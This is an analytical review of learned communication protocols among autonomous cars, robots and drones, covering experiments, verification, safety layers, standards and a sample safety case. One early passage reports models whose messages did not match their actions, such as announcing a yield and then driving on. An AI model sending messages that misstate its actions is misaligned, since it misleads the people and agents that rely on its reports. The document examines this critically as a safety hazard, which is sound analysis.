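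The models sometimes had trouble with complicated messages and eventually converged on short signals such as "hold" and "go". A standard message with a few fixed codes would be just as readable for these signals and much faster. Plain English is more useful for situations that the standard's designers did not foresee. A car could send a coded warning at once and follow it with an explanation in plain English.

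Readable messages can also be misleading. In one of the competing methods, the models sometimes wrote messages that did not match their actions. A car that sends the message "I will yield" and then drives on is more dangerous than one that sends no message, if other drivers believe it.

### What simulated traffic leaves out

In IntNet's mixed scenarios, at least half the cars communicate, and in Resnick and colleagues' communicating teams they all do. If 4% of cars on a real road were equipped to communicate and evenly spread, about one pair in 625 could exchange messages. At the 25% that TechInsights forecasts for China by 2030, it would be one in 16. A policy trained where many cars communicate might treat a lack of messages as a sign that the road is clear, even when an approaching car has no radio.

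The human drivers in these simulators are also easy to predict. In IntNet they follow a standard formula for keeping their distance and changing lanes, and the background vehicles in *CoopReflect* follow scripts. Real drivers may brake late because they are looking at a phone, or wave another car through. *CoLMDriver* (2025), a paper on another system that uses language models to negotiate between cars, warns that learned cooperative policies perform worse when several vehicles interact in unfamiliar ways.

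Manufacturers would face another problem as their fleets age. The Toyota engineer quoted by Traffic Technology Today put a vehicle's lifespan at 11 to 16 years and called for new systems to remain compatible with older ones. If a manufacturer retrained a learned encoder for its new cars, older cars might misread their messages. To prevent this, the manufacturer would have to update every car at once or keep the old code in use. None of the driving experiments described here tests cars from separate training runs or from different generations of one system.

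Rare accidents are hard to measure, even in a simulator. Cui and colleagues deliberately include dangerous situations, which is more informative than waiting for them to occur in ordinary traffic. But they tested their distilled model on only 90 episodes in each of its best scenarios, so even with no collisions, the true collision rate could be about 3%. Converting that rate into accidents per kilometre would require knowing how often real cars encounter the same situation.

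## Evidence from robots and industrial systems

Researchers have tried learned communication on physical robots, usually in laboratories and in teams of two to five. The trials differ in how much of the protocol researchers left to training, and in an early one at Delft University of Technology they left very little.

### Learning when to ask

Serra-Gómez, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning scalable and efficient communication policies for multi-robot collision avoidance*, trained simulated quadrotors (small four-rotor aircraft) to choose, twenty times a second, which of the others, if any, to ask for flight plans. Each plan listed the positions a craft's planner had computed for the next second. The receiving craft then used model predictive control, a conventional method that computes the best short path, carries out its first step and starts again. If a craft had not asked a neighbour,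 it used the neighbour's last plan. If the neighbour had strayed more than 10 cm from that plan, the craft assumed that the neighbour was moving at a constant velocity.

The agents therefore learned only when to communicate and with whom. Engineers specified the content of the messages, so anyone reading a log can compare each plan with where the craft went.

The reward penalized both collisions and requests. The planner could often avoid a neighbouring craft by predicting its path, so skipping a request seldom led to a crash and the policy had little to learn from. During training, Serra-Gómez and colleagues therefore made the planner ignore any craft that had not received a request. They restored the predictions for testing.

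With 12 simulated craft, the policy's collision rate was within 0.4 percentage points of the rate with constant plan sharing. Even in the most demanding scenarios, the policy made fewer than 30% as many requests as constant sharing, and fewer than half as many as a rule under which craft shared plans when within 4.25 metres of each other. With 24 craft, twice as many as in training, the collision rate rose by less than 10 percentage points, about as much as with constant sharing.

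The engineered rules in this comparison used only distance. A simpler learned policy that evaluated each neighbour separately, using its relative position and velocity, did about as well as the full network. A hand-written rule such as "ask if our current velocities will bring us within a metre of each other" might therefore have done well too, but the study did not include one.

On real Parrot Bebop 2 quadrotors, the policy steered two and then three craft past each other without collisions. Two craft on parallel paths sent no requests. But a motion-capture system tracked the craft, and a computer ran the policy and planner and sent commands to the craft, so the craft apparently never sent plans to each other by radio. The method also assumes perfect, instant communication. Its collision limits were soft constraints, which the planner can break, with a penalty, if it finds no path that satisfies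 them all.

### Robots that exchange learned vectors

Recent hardware studies mostly reverse this division of labour. Engineers decide who communicates and how often, and training determines what the messages contain. Many of these systems use graph neural networks, in which each robot combines its own encoded observation with vectors from its neighbours, sometimes over several rounds. *A Framework for Real-World Multi-Robot Systems Running Decentralized GNN-Based Policies* (Blumenkamp, Morad and colleagues, 2021) describes its trial as the first to run such policies on a decentralised team of real robots with direct links between them.

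*Graph Neural Planning and Predictive Control for Multi-Robot Communication-Constrained Unlabeled Motion Planning* (Goarin, Zhou and Loianno, 2026) describes a team of four interchangeable quadrotors that divide a set of goals among themselves. Each robot exchanges vectors of 64 numbers with up to two neighbours, in two rounds, and its network then outputs a nearby point to fly to. A predictive controller flies the robot there while keeping a minimum distance from other robots and staying within the motors' limits. The network learned by imitating the Hungarian algorithm, a conventional method that finds the best assignment when one computer has all the information.

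In simulation, ten simplified robots reached 94.6% of their goals within 40 seconds. With simulated quadrotors, total message delays of up to 0.2 seconds lengthened the task by 4% to 6%, and delays of 0.6 seconds lengthened it by 32% to 39%. Four real quadrotors, each running the planner and controller on board, reached every formation the researchers tried. They flew in a motion-capture room at no more than about 0.5 metres per second, and each round of messages took 26 milliseconds on average. The paper does not give the number of trials or identify the radio.

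**Three ground robots.** In *NeuroMesh*, Zhou, Shetye and colleagues (2026) tested a policy trained by reinforcement learning to drive robots to their targets without collisions. It succeeded 80% of the time in simulation and 60% on real robots, even though the system corrected faulty turning speeds during the real runs. They attribute the gap mainly to turning, so the messages may have little to do with it.

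The radio measurements are more informative. The robots carried mesh radios, which pass messages directly between machines without a central access point. Over 1 to 7 metres indoors, 128-byte control messages took 4.8 milliseconds to arrive and 0.3% were lost, using the best of the communication software tested. Messages of 3.15 megabytes, containing learned image features, took 2.7 seconds and 10.9% were lost. A robot moving at half a metre per second would travel more than a metre before such a message arrived.

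Zhou and colleagues also assigned goals to five robots outdoors. They report success rates such as 93.92%, which cannot come from the 20 runs they describe. With five goals per run, there would be 100 goals in total, so every rate would be a whole percentage.

**Three two-armed robots.** Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EgoSwarm*, trained robots to sort laundry, load a box onto a cart and position a wire harness, a bundle of cables. The policy learned by imitation from about 50 hours of recordings of people working together, plus robot demonstrations. Each robot sends its neighbours vectors of 128 numbers. The receiver weights the message from robot $j$ to robot $i$ by

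$$\gamma_{ij}=\exp(-\lambda_u u_{ij}-\lambda_t\Delta t_{ij})\cdot\text{sigmoid}\big[\lambda_q(q_{ij}-q_0)\big],$$

where $u_{ij}$ is uncertainty about the other robot's position and contacts, $\Delta t_{ij}$ the message's age and $q_{ij}$ the quality of the link. The $\lambda$ values set how much each factor counts, and $q_0$ is a threshold for link quality. The table shows how many of the 30 trials per task succeeded, and the mean success rate across the three tasks.

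| Method | Laundry | Box | Wire harness | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 6 | 8 | 3 | 18.9% |
| Learned, no messages | 13 | 14 | 11 | 42.2% |
| Learned, ordinary message weighting | 19 | 17 | 9 | 50.0% |
| Learned, one policy sees everything | 24 | 15 | 14 | 58.9% |
| EgoSwarm | 24 | 22 | 19 | 72.2% |

EgoSwarm receives both messages and named facts about its partners, such as distance and contact with a shared object. The experiment has no version with these facts but without messages, so EgoSwarm's lead does not measure the value of its messages. Removing the facts reduced its mean to 38.9%, below the 50.0% of the ordinary messaging system, which never had them. The reduced version may therefore be a poor guide to how much the facts contribute.

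When the researchers dropped 30% of messages and delayed the rest by an extra 100 milliseconds, the mean success rate fell to 66.7%, or five fewer successes in 90 trials. Training had included simulated message losses and delays. The small drop could mean that the robots cope well with a poor connection, or that they rely little on the messages.

In Koirala and Campbell's study, four real Thymios, which are small wheeled robots, ran the simulator-trained policy without retraining. The policy gave each robot a point slightly ahead of it, and a simple controller steered the robot towards that point. The robots swapped diagonal positions without any extra safety layer, but the paper gives no success rate for them.

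| Trial | Link between robots | Result on robots | Result in simulation | Engineered safety layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2 and 3 quadrotors | Apparently none | No collisions in three scenarios | Nearly as safe as constant sharing | Planner with soft limits |
| Goarin and colleagues, 4 quadrotors | Radio not named | Reached all formations | 94.6% of goals (10 robots) | Controller with distance limits |
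| Zhou and colleagues, 3 ground robots | Mesh radio | 60% | 80% | None described |
| EgoSwarm, 3 two-armed robots | Radio not named | 72.2% | Not simulated | None described |
| Koirala and Campbell, 4 wheeled robots | Radio not named | Completed the swap shown | 97% | None |

In the four studies from 2026, only Zhou and colleagues' driving policy learned its messages from reward. The others learned by imitation, which largely avoids the joint exploration problem because every training example shows what the receiver should do. Their success is therefore weak evidence about whether trial and error would find a useful protocol on the same tasks.

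The studies also measure success differently, from goals reached to whole tasks completed, so their results cannot be used to rank the methods. Wittner calls for standard benchmarks that measure the performance of whole systems.

### Warehouses and shared networks

The wire-harness experiment tested an industrial task on a test bed, and its rule-based baseline succeeded in only three of 30 trials. Factories normally use fixtures and carefully timed movements for repetitive jobs, which could be a much stronger baseline.

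The evidence for warehouse fleets comes from a simulator. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (Sun, Xu and Malikopoulos, 2026) divides 20 to 100 robots into four groups. Each group has a coordinator that controls its robots and exchanges messages with the other three coordinators. Engineers specified that these messages contain every robot's position and last move. If a message is lost, a trained network estimates its contents.

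The learned code is inside each coordinator. One network turns the information from other groups into one of a limited number of codes with no preset meaning, and another uses that code to propose moves. With eight codes, for example, at most 3 bits of information about the other groups could influence the proposal. An engineer can read the messages between groups but can't directly see how a coordinator uses them.

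A safety filter then checks the proposed moves one step ahead. It rejects any move into a cell that a robot from a neighbouring group could also enter, and looks for the smallest change that makes the whole set of moves safe. If it finds none, the entire group waits. No collisions occurred in 100 test episodes at each of five team sizes, with 20% of messages lost, and the filter changed fewer than 8% of moves.

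The filter makes the result more convincing, but its guarantee holds only when the positions it uses are correct. After a lost message, the filter uses an estimated position, and an error of one cell could allow a collision. The paper reports success rates with up to 60% of messages lost, but it reports collision rates only for 20% message loss. No collisions occurred in 100 episodes at that level, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3% per episode.

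The filter can also stop robots unnecessarily. Suppose two robots from different groups face each other in an aisle with one free cell between them. Either could enter it, so the filter forbids both. Large groups add another problem. With 25 robots in a group, five possible moves each and changes to at most two robots, there are

$$1+25\cdot4+\binom{25}{2}\cdot4^2=4{,}901$$

sets of moves to consider, but the filter examines at most 500. It could therefore make a whole group wait although a safe set of moves exists. On average it needed no more than 36 attempts, so this may be rare.

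Sun and colleagues found that their method outperformed IC3Net and another learned system. They did not compare it with a conventional route planner, although they acknowledge that centralised planners coordinate large warehouse fleets well. The study therefore gives a warehouse operator little reason to switch from a conventional planner.

Small pilots may also not reveal how much a fleet depends on its messages. *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) replaced 20% or 50% of the messages between simulated agents with random numbers. The success rate fell with 48 or more agents, but teams of up to 32 could still solve simpler tasks with half of the messages random. A warehouse operator who tested 20 robots with a faulty radio might see no problem until after buying 40 more.

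In *Learning To Communicate Over An Unknown Shared Network*, Agarwal, Asija and colleagues (2025) focused on the network rather than the robots. They trained a policy in simulation for agents that each communicate with a nearby server, varying a single parameter to imitate many network conditions. They then tested the policy on real Wi-Fi with 5 to 50 agents and on cellular links, where round trips took between 0.07 and 0.83 seconds. The slowest was longer than any delay in Goarin and colleagues' simulations, so a fleet that planned its routes their way would need a faster link.

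### Hazards of a shared workplace

A person walking across a warehouse floor sends no messages and doesn't follow the robots' learned conventions. Koirala and Campbell simulated a similar problem by making two agents head straight for their goals and ignore the other agents. In teams of four, the collision rate rose from 3% to 19%. People may be more careful than those agents, but they also stop, turn back and carry things that hide them from sensors. As described, the warehouse filter would not protect people, because it checks only for walls, shelves and other robots. A separate system would have to detect people and stop the robots, regardless of what their messages contained.

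Koirala and Campbell assume that all agents share one policy and one communication protocol, and EgoSwarm's robots all run copies of the same network. But a warehouse may buy its forklifts from one company and its shelf-carrying robots from another. The two companies' robots probably couldn't use each other's learned vectors, just as Chauhan and Bera's separately trained teams couldn't. The flight plans in the Delft study avoid this problem because another company's robot could use a list of future positions if both companies agreed on the units and the coordinate system, even if it had learned to ask at different times.

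In Goarin and colleagues' published algorithm, a fault in one quadrotor can spread to others because each waits, with no time limit, for messages from all its neighbours before it continues planning. Suppose B listens to A, and C listens to B. If A's radio fails, B gets stuck in the first round and never sends its message for the second. C then gets stuck too, although it never communicated with A. The controllers would still keep the quadrotors apart, but the team would stop making new plans.

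NeuroMesh lets designers choose whether robots wait for every message or continue with those that have arrived. Continuing prevents a late or missing message from holding up the other robots, but they must then act on incomplete information. It does not help if robot A sends wrong numbers on time, because robot B would mix them into its own vector in the first round and pass the result to robot C in the second. Murimi's simulation of traffic lights showed that disconnecting a suspect machine may not solve the problem either.

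On a production line, faults also spread through the flow of parts. If the middle robot in a chain stops accepting parts, the one before it has nowhere to put them and the one after it has none to work on.

### A team with one updated robot

A software update can cause a failure even when every robot and link works as designed. In the laundry task, for example, robot A hands a garment to B, which passes it to C. A must hold on until B has a firm grip. Liu, Chen and colleagues found two common failures in the systems they compared with EgoSwarm: the giver lets go too early, or each robot waits for the other to act.

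Suppose, to simplify, that B's message is a single number. The old A has learned to let go when the number is above 0.5 (the thresholds here are invented). The company then retrains the whole team in a simulator because B is getting a new gripper. The retrained A lets go only when the number is above 0.8.

| What B is doing | Old B sends | New B sends |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| In position, gripper still open | 0.3 | 0.7 |
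| Holding firmly | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The old team and the new team both work perfectly, but the company updates only B, because only B has new hardware. The new B moves into position and sends 0.7, and the old A responds by letting go. If A makes 30 decisions a second and B's gripper needs 0.4 seconds to close, the part falls before B has hold of it. A then fetches the next part and drops it the same way, while C waits.

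Checks on the communication link would not detect the error, because the message comes from the right robot, arrives on time and has the right format. EgoSwarm's weighting formula would not catch it either, because uncertainty, age and link quality do not show whether two robots use the same code. A brief inspection of the messages might miss it too, since two of the three signals have not changed. With vectors of 128 numbers instead of one, an engineer would have no obvious threshold to compare.

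The order of updates also matters. If the company had updated A first, the new A would have waited for 0.9 from the old B, and the handover would have worked. A successful test of one mixed pair therefore does not show that the opposite pair is safe. If each robot has a different role and can run the old or the new software, a team of three has eight possible combinations and a team of ten has 1,024. Testing only the all-old and all-new teams covers two combinations in either case.

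The hardware trials described here do not mix software versions, so they do not measure how often such failures would occur. Updating every robot at once would avoid mixed teams, but a robot that is charging or under repair may miss the update, and a bad update would also have to be undone on every robot at once. The company could instead retrain B with the old A and C held fixed, which would make B keep to the code they already use but limit how much it can improve its messages.

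Adding a version number to each message would let A recognise a code it has not trained with. Four bits are enough for 16 versions and add little to a vector of 128 numbers. A would then need a safe response, such as holding the part and calling for help. In Goarin and colleagues' algorithm, simply rejecting the message would leave the robot waiting indefinitely.

For the handover, an engineered check may be simpler. Robot A could pull gently on the part and let go only if it detects that robot B is holding on. The learned messages could still help the two robots approach each other smoothly, but a misinterpreted message would then cause a delay instead of a dropped part.

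## What safety assurance requires of a learned protocol

Before a company could deploy the handover robots, it would have to convince an inspector or insurer that they were safe enough. The usual way is to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. This argument is harder to make when nobody designed the protocol, and some engineers would say it is impossible until someone has decoded the messages.

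### The argument for interpretability

The argument has three premises:

1. To assure a system, engineers must identify its hazards.
2. Some hazards arise because one agent misunderstands another's message.
3. Engineers cannot list those hazards if they don't know what the messages mean.

The European Union (2026) makes the first premise a legal requirement for machinery. Under its Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer must identify the hazards a machine may create, estimate the severity and likelihood of injury, and then remove or reduce the risk. If several machines work together as a unit, the assessment must include the risks from their interaction. The dropped part and the separately trained partners that Chauhan and Bera paired both illustrate the second premise.

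The third premise is weaker than it looks. An engineer can identify the hazard "robot A lets go before robot B has a grip" from what A is able to do, without knowing what any message means. But without the meanings, the engineer can't tell which message makes A let go or when B sends it. The argument therefore shows only that engineers cannot estimate how often the accident will happen by reasoning from the messages. They could still measure the failure rate directly, or build the system so that no message can cause the harm.

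### Can enough testing replace understanding?

A serious objection to requiring that people understand a learned protocol is that a system can be shown to be safe without being understood. Nobody can say what most of the numbers inside a camera's neural network mean, and driving examiners license people without understanding their brains. If a fleet runs long enough without hurting anyone, its failure rate must be low, whatever its codes mean. The strength of this objection depends on the failure rate that someone has to demonstrate.

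Suppose dangerous failures occur at random, at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below $\lambda$, testers need this probability to be no more than 0.05, so

$$T\ge\frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda}\approx\frac{3}{10^{-8}}=3\times10^{8}\text{ hours}$$

for a rate of 1 in 100 million hours. ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, uses the same figure as a target for random hardware failures in the most critical functions. One machine would need about 34,000 years to accumulate the hours. Ten thousand machines running day and night would need 3.4 years, and a single failure would raise the requirement to about 474 million hours.

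A thousand copies of a simulator, each running a thousand times faster than real time, could get through the hours in 12.5 days. But they would measure the failure rate of the simulated robots, and the real robots' rate could differ. The ground robots in the NeuroMesh trial did clearly worse in reality than in simulation, and a modelling error that matters once in ten million hours would be far harder to notice than that gap.

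Retraining can produce a different code, and hours logged with one code are weak evidence about another, so the count of hours has to start again. A company could start from the old network, limit how much retraining changes it, and argue that some of the evidence carries over. It would then have to show that the code had not changed in ways that affect safety, which requires some understanding of the code.

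Testing works for modest targets. Showing that a protocol stops a production line less than once in 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours without a stoppage, or four months on one line. Testing alone cannot realistically show that a protocol meets a target for injuries. *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a guide to the main industrial safety standard by the engineering consultancy Gofore, says that how much statistical testing non-deterministic algorithms need is an open question.

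### What formal verification adds

A model checker works through the states that a mathematical model can reach and calculates how likely the bad ones are, so it doesn't need to observe failures. Farooq and Iqbal extracted decision trees from their drones' networks, turned them into such a model and checked 18 properties. The model met 16, including all five safety properties. The calculated probability of any collision among five drones in a 200-step episode was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. When the original networks were simulated for 10,000 episodes, collisions occurred in 0.2% of them.

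The guarantee does not carry over from the trees to the networks, however. Farooq and Iqbal prove that the networks' failure probability exceeds the trees' by at most the number of steps multiplied by the rate at which the two disagree:

$$200\times0.021=4.2.$$

This bound rules nothing out because no probability can exceed 1. They acknowledge this and rely on the simulated episodes instead, so the assurance again depends on testing.

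The safety margin is also thinner than the paper reports. The model estimates the behaviour of surrounding drones from recorded runs, and the paper allows for an error of up to 0.08 percentage points in each pair's collision probability. Seven drones form 21 pairs, so the errors could add up to 1.68 percentage points. Adding this to the calculated 0.41% gives about 2.1%, whereas the paper concludes that the total stays well below 1%.

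Even the favourable figure of 0.3% per episode is far too high for a road or factory. If each step lasted one second, it would mean a collision about every 19 hours of operation. The method is still useful for finding bad protocols early, since a full check of five drones took only 52 minutes. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) develops a way to verify systems of several neural networks with memory, which might eventually make the trees unnecessary.

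### An independent layer that checks every action

The other way to deal with messages whose meanings are unknown is to limit what they can do. A safety layer is a separate program that checks each action the policy proposes and changes the dangerous ones. If the layer doesn't rely on the learned messages, a misread message may waste time but can't cause a crash unless something else also fails.

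This also makes testing feasible. Suppose the policy proposes a dangerous action less than once in 10,000 hours, and the layer misses fewer than one in 10,000 of these. If the two kinds of failure are independent, accidents happen less than once in 100 million hours. Demonstrating that the policy meets its limit takes 30,000 hours of testing, while demonstrating the accident rate directly would take 300 million.

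*Safe Heterogeneous Multi-Agent RL with Communication Regularization for Coordinated Target Acquisition* (Calzolari, Sumathy and colleagues, 2026) combined learned messages with a safety layer for two simulated drones and a ground robot. Before each move, the layer calculates the area each neighbour could reach in the next tenth of a second at top speed. It then scales the proposed command down, if necessary to zero, until the robot's path avoids those areas. At the assumed top speed of 10 metres per second, robots with a radius of half a metre must keep their centres about two metres apart, a large distance in a 10-metre arena.

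The layer also has a flaw because it can weaken a command but cannot reverse it. The drones' commands are forces, so a moving drone keeps coasting when its command drops to zero, and weakening a braking command makes it stop later. The paper gives no collision counts, so its results cannot show how much this matters.

A central layer can coordinate the whole team's corrections, but it first needs every robot's position and proposed action, so it may depend on the same radio that carries the messages. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) found that each calculation in one such layer took 0.3 milliseconds for three robots and 16.9 milliseconds for twenty. The longer time is a third of the interval between decisions, and neither time includes collecting the data. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov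 Decision Processes* (2026) gives each agent its own filter and reports high task success with no collisions in some settings.

Gadipudi and colleagues also removed the filter from a policy that had trained behind it, and the robots collided in 98.3% of episodes. The filter had corrected every dangerous action the policy proposed during training, so the policy never experienced the consequences. This is a problem for the calculation above, because a policy trained behind a layer may propose dangerous actions constantly and depend on the layer for nearly all of its safety.

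### A policy that stays safe in silence

Gadipudi and colleagues addressed this by teaching the policy to imitate the filter's corrections in artificial near-collisions, then removing the filter. The resulting robots act only on what they sense nearby and send no messages. They had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes. In the hardest setting, with three robots and four obstacles, 93% to 95% reached their goals, about as many as with the filter in place. Policies trained with three robots did less well in teams of twenty, colliding in 3.3% of episodes with random starting positions. In 17 of 18 flights with real quadrotors, every craft reached its goal without contact.

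They also prove a bound on collisions themselves, which the theorems on lost reward could not provide. Let $h$ be the distance between a robot and an obstacle beyond the required safety margin. The filter's rule is that $h$ may shrink no faster than $\alpha h$ per second. If a robot starts outside the margin, and its policy breaks this rule by at most $\bar\nu$ metres per second, then at every later step

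$$h\ge-\frac{\bar\nu}{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=1$ per second and $\bar\nu=0.05$, the robot never gets more than 5 centimetres into its margin. This bound applies to robots that can change velocity instantly. For robots with momentum, the equivalent bound could let the robot use up most of the margin, so Gadipudi and colleagues relied on tests instead.

Such a policy gives up any action that the agent's own sensors cannot justify. A car that can see 20 metres of road, reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared has to stay below about 46 km/h to stop within the distance it can see. Designers could let messages slow the car down but not take it above that speed. The car would then not hit a stationary truck because of a false "all clear", but it also could not use messages to get through a blind junction faster.

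A policy that drives safely without messages may still act unsafely when it receives a false one. Designers therefore have to limit how every possible message can affect the agent's actions. A robustness certificate helps only if the honest messages themselves lead to safe actions.

### Learned timing with engineered content

With a design like that of the Delft quadrotors, engineers can work out what would happen if each field of a flight plan were wrong. The learned part can still fail by not asking for a plan when it matters. A fixed rule could cover the worst cases, for example by making every craft announce an emergency stop.

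This design rules out discovering useful information that no engineer thought to include. That may not matter where engineers know what the receiver is missing. In Chauhan and Bera's two-arm task, the engineered four-symbol code worked far better than the learned one. I expect most early industrial uses to follow this design.

### What current rules ask for

ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics in production road vehicles, including interactions between systems. According to ISO's summary, the draft third edition does not cover nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. It is hard to call a learned code a malfunction if it works exactly as trained but misleads another manufacturer's car. The comment period on a working draft of the third edition ended in March 2026 (ISO, 2026), so the 2018 edition still applies.

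ISO 21448 addresses much of that gap by covering functions that work as designed but are not good enough. It calls for developers to look for the conditions that trigger a hazard. With a learned protocol, those conditions include particular messages, which are hard to search for without knowing what they do. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, calls for a safety case but lets the developer choose the argument. None of the three standards appears to prescribe a test of whether separately trained cars give a learned message the same meaning.

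**Industrial systems.** IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and its 2010 edition is still current. Voting on the new software part closed on November 13, 2026. That part adds requirements for regression testing, which means repeating tests after a change and is therefore directly relevant to retraining (IEC, 2026). The companion part on complete systems adds requirements on single causes that disable several protections at once (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

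According to Gofore, the new edition also includes the "black channel" approach to communication. Engineers using it assume that the network may do anything to a message, so they put checks such as sequence numbers, time limits and error-detecting codes at both ends. These checks catch lost, late and corrupted messages, but not a misread one like robot B's 0.7. ISO 10218, which covers industrial robots and their work cells, concentrates on hazards to people and on protections such as stops and speed limits, and it offers no way to check a learned code.

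**EU machinery law.** The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, has the most to say about machines that communicate. Among other things, it requires that:

- connecting a machine to another device, including a remote one, does not lead to a hazardous situation;
- a failed wireless control link or an interrupted network does not lead to one either;
- a piece that the machine is holding does not fall;
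- the machine can report which safety-relevant software it is running.

These rules would forbid dropping the part, but they don't prescribe how to show that this won't happen. A separate rule requires some autonomous machines to explain their planned actions in a way human operators can understand, but no equivalent rule requires that people be able to read the messages machines send each other.

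A July 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act postponed its duties for high-risk systems. Stand-alone systems have until December 2, 2027, as the National Law Review reported that month. For AI built into regulated products, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives August 2, 2028. For machinery, *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must now write the high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation instead, to apply by August 2, 2028. EUROGIP's occupational safety briefing, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), points out that the practical effect depends on wording not yet written. Road vehicles were already outside most of the Act's direct requirements because they have their own approval rules.

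The amendment also affects which protocols count as safety components. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), AI that only improves performance does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A protocol installed to speed up a warehouse would therefore count if a misread code could cause a collision. A manufacturer with a good independent safety layer might argue that the layer prevents such collisions. That argument would give designers a legal reason to limit what messages can do.

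### A specimen safety case

Suppose a company wants to run 20 robots from one manufacturer in a warehouse where people also work. At blind crossings, each robot broadcasts one of 16 learned codes. Each robot also has a separate brake controller with its own laser scanner, which keeps the speed low enough for the robot to stop within the distance it can see. The controller receives no messages. The company needs to show that a robot causes a dangerous collision less than once in 100 million operating hours. The numbers are illustrative.

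| Claim | Test that would support it |
|---|---|
| 1. Every robot uses the same frozen version of the code | Add a robot with another version and check that the others reject its codes and slow down |
| 2. No message can override the brake controller | Inspect every path from the radio, then send all combinations of codes and silence from three neighbours in 10,000 situations |
| 3. The controller misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 dangerous commands | Issue 30,000 varied dangerous commands around dummies without a miss |
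| 4. The policy gives a dangerous command less than once in 10,000 hours | Run the real fleet for 30,000 robot-hours and find none in the controllers' logs |
| 5. No single cause defeats both policy and controller | Introduce shared faults, such as dust, wet floors and low voltage |
| 6. Lost and late messages cause no collisions | Start outages of increasing length at the worst moment, counting collisions and stoppages separately |
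| 7. A hijacked robot cannot use its codes to cause a collision | Let an attacker learn to choose one robot's codes, with repeated attempts against the full system |
| 8. Engineers can investigate a near miss | Have them predict the response to inserted codes, including rare ones, before seeing it |
| 9. One failed robot does not stop the warehouse | Disable a robot at the busiest crossing and time the recovery |

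The second test involves 17 possible inputs from each of three neighbours, or 4,913 combinations. Running every combination in 10,000 situations would take about 49 million runs, which is feasible for a small network in simulation. The third test would take about three weeks at one command a minute. The fourth would take about two months with 20 robots running continuously.

Claims 3 and 4 together yield the target rate, but only if claim 5 holds. A wet floor, for example, could make a robot slide into a crossing and also make its controller underestimate the stopping distance. Engineers can test only the shared causes they think of, so claim 5 is the weakest in the case. The company would also need somewhat longer tests to claim 95% confidence overall, because two results at 95% confidence guarantee only 90% confidence that both are true.

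Only claim 8 depends directly on knowing what the codes do. The company could defend the collision rate without it, but after a near miss it might be impossible to tell which message contributed or whether the same thing would happen again.

If the company retrained the robots, it would have to repeat the tests for claims 4 and 6 to 9 and the message trials for claim 2. The brake controller would not have changed, so its 30,000 test commands would still count unless the new policy made a different kind of dangerous mistake.
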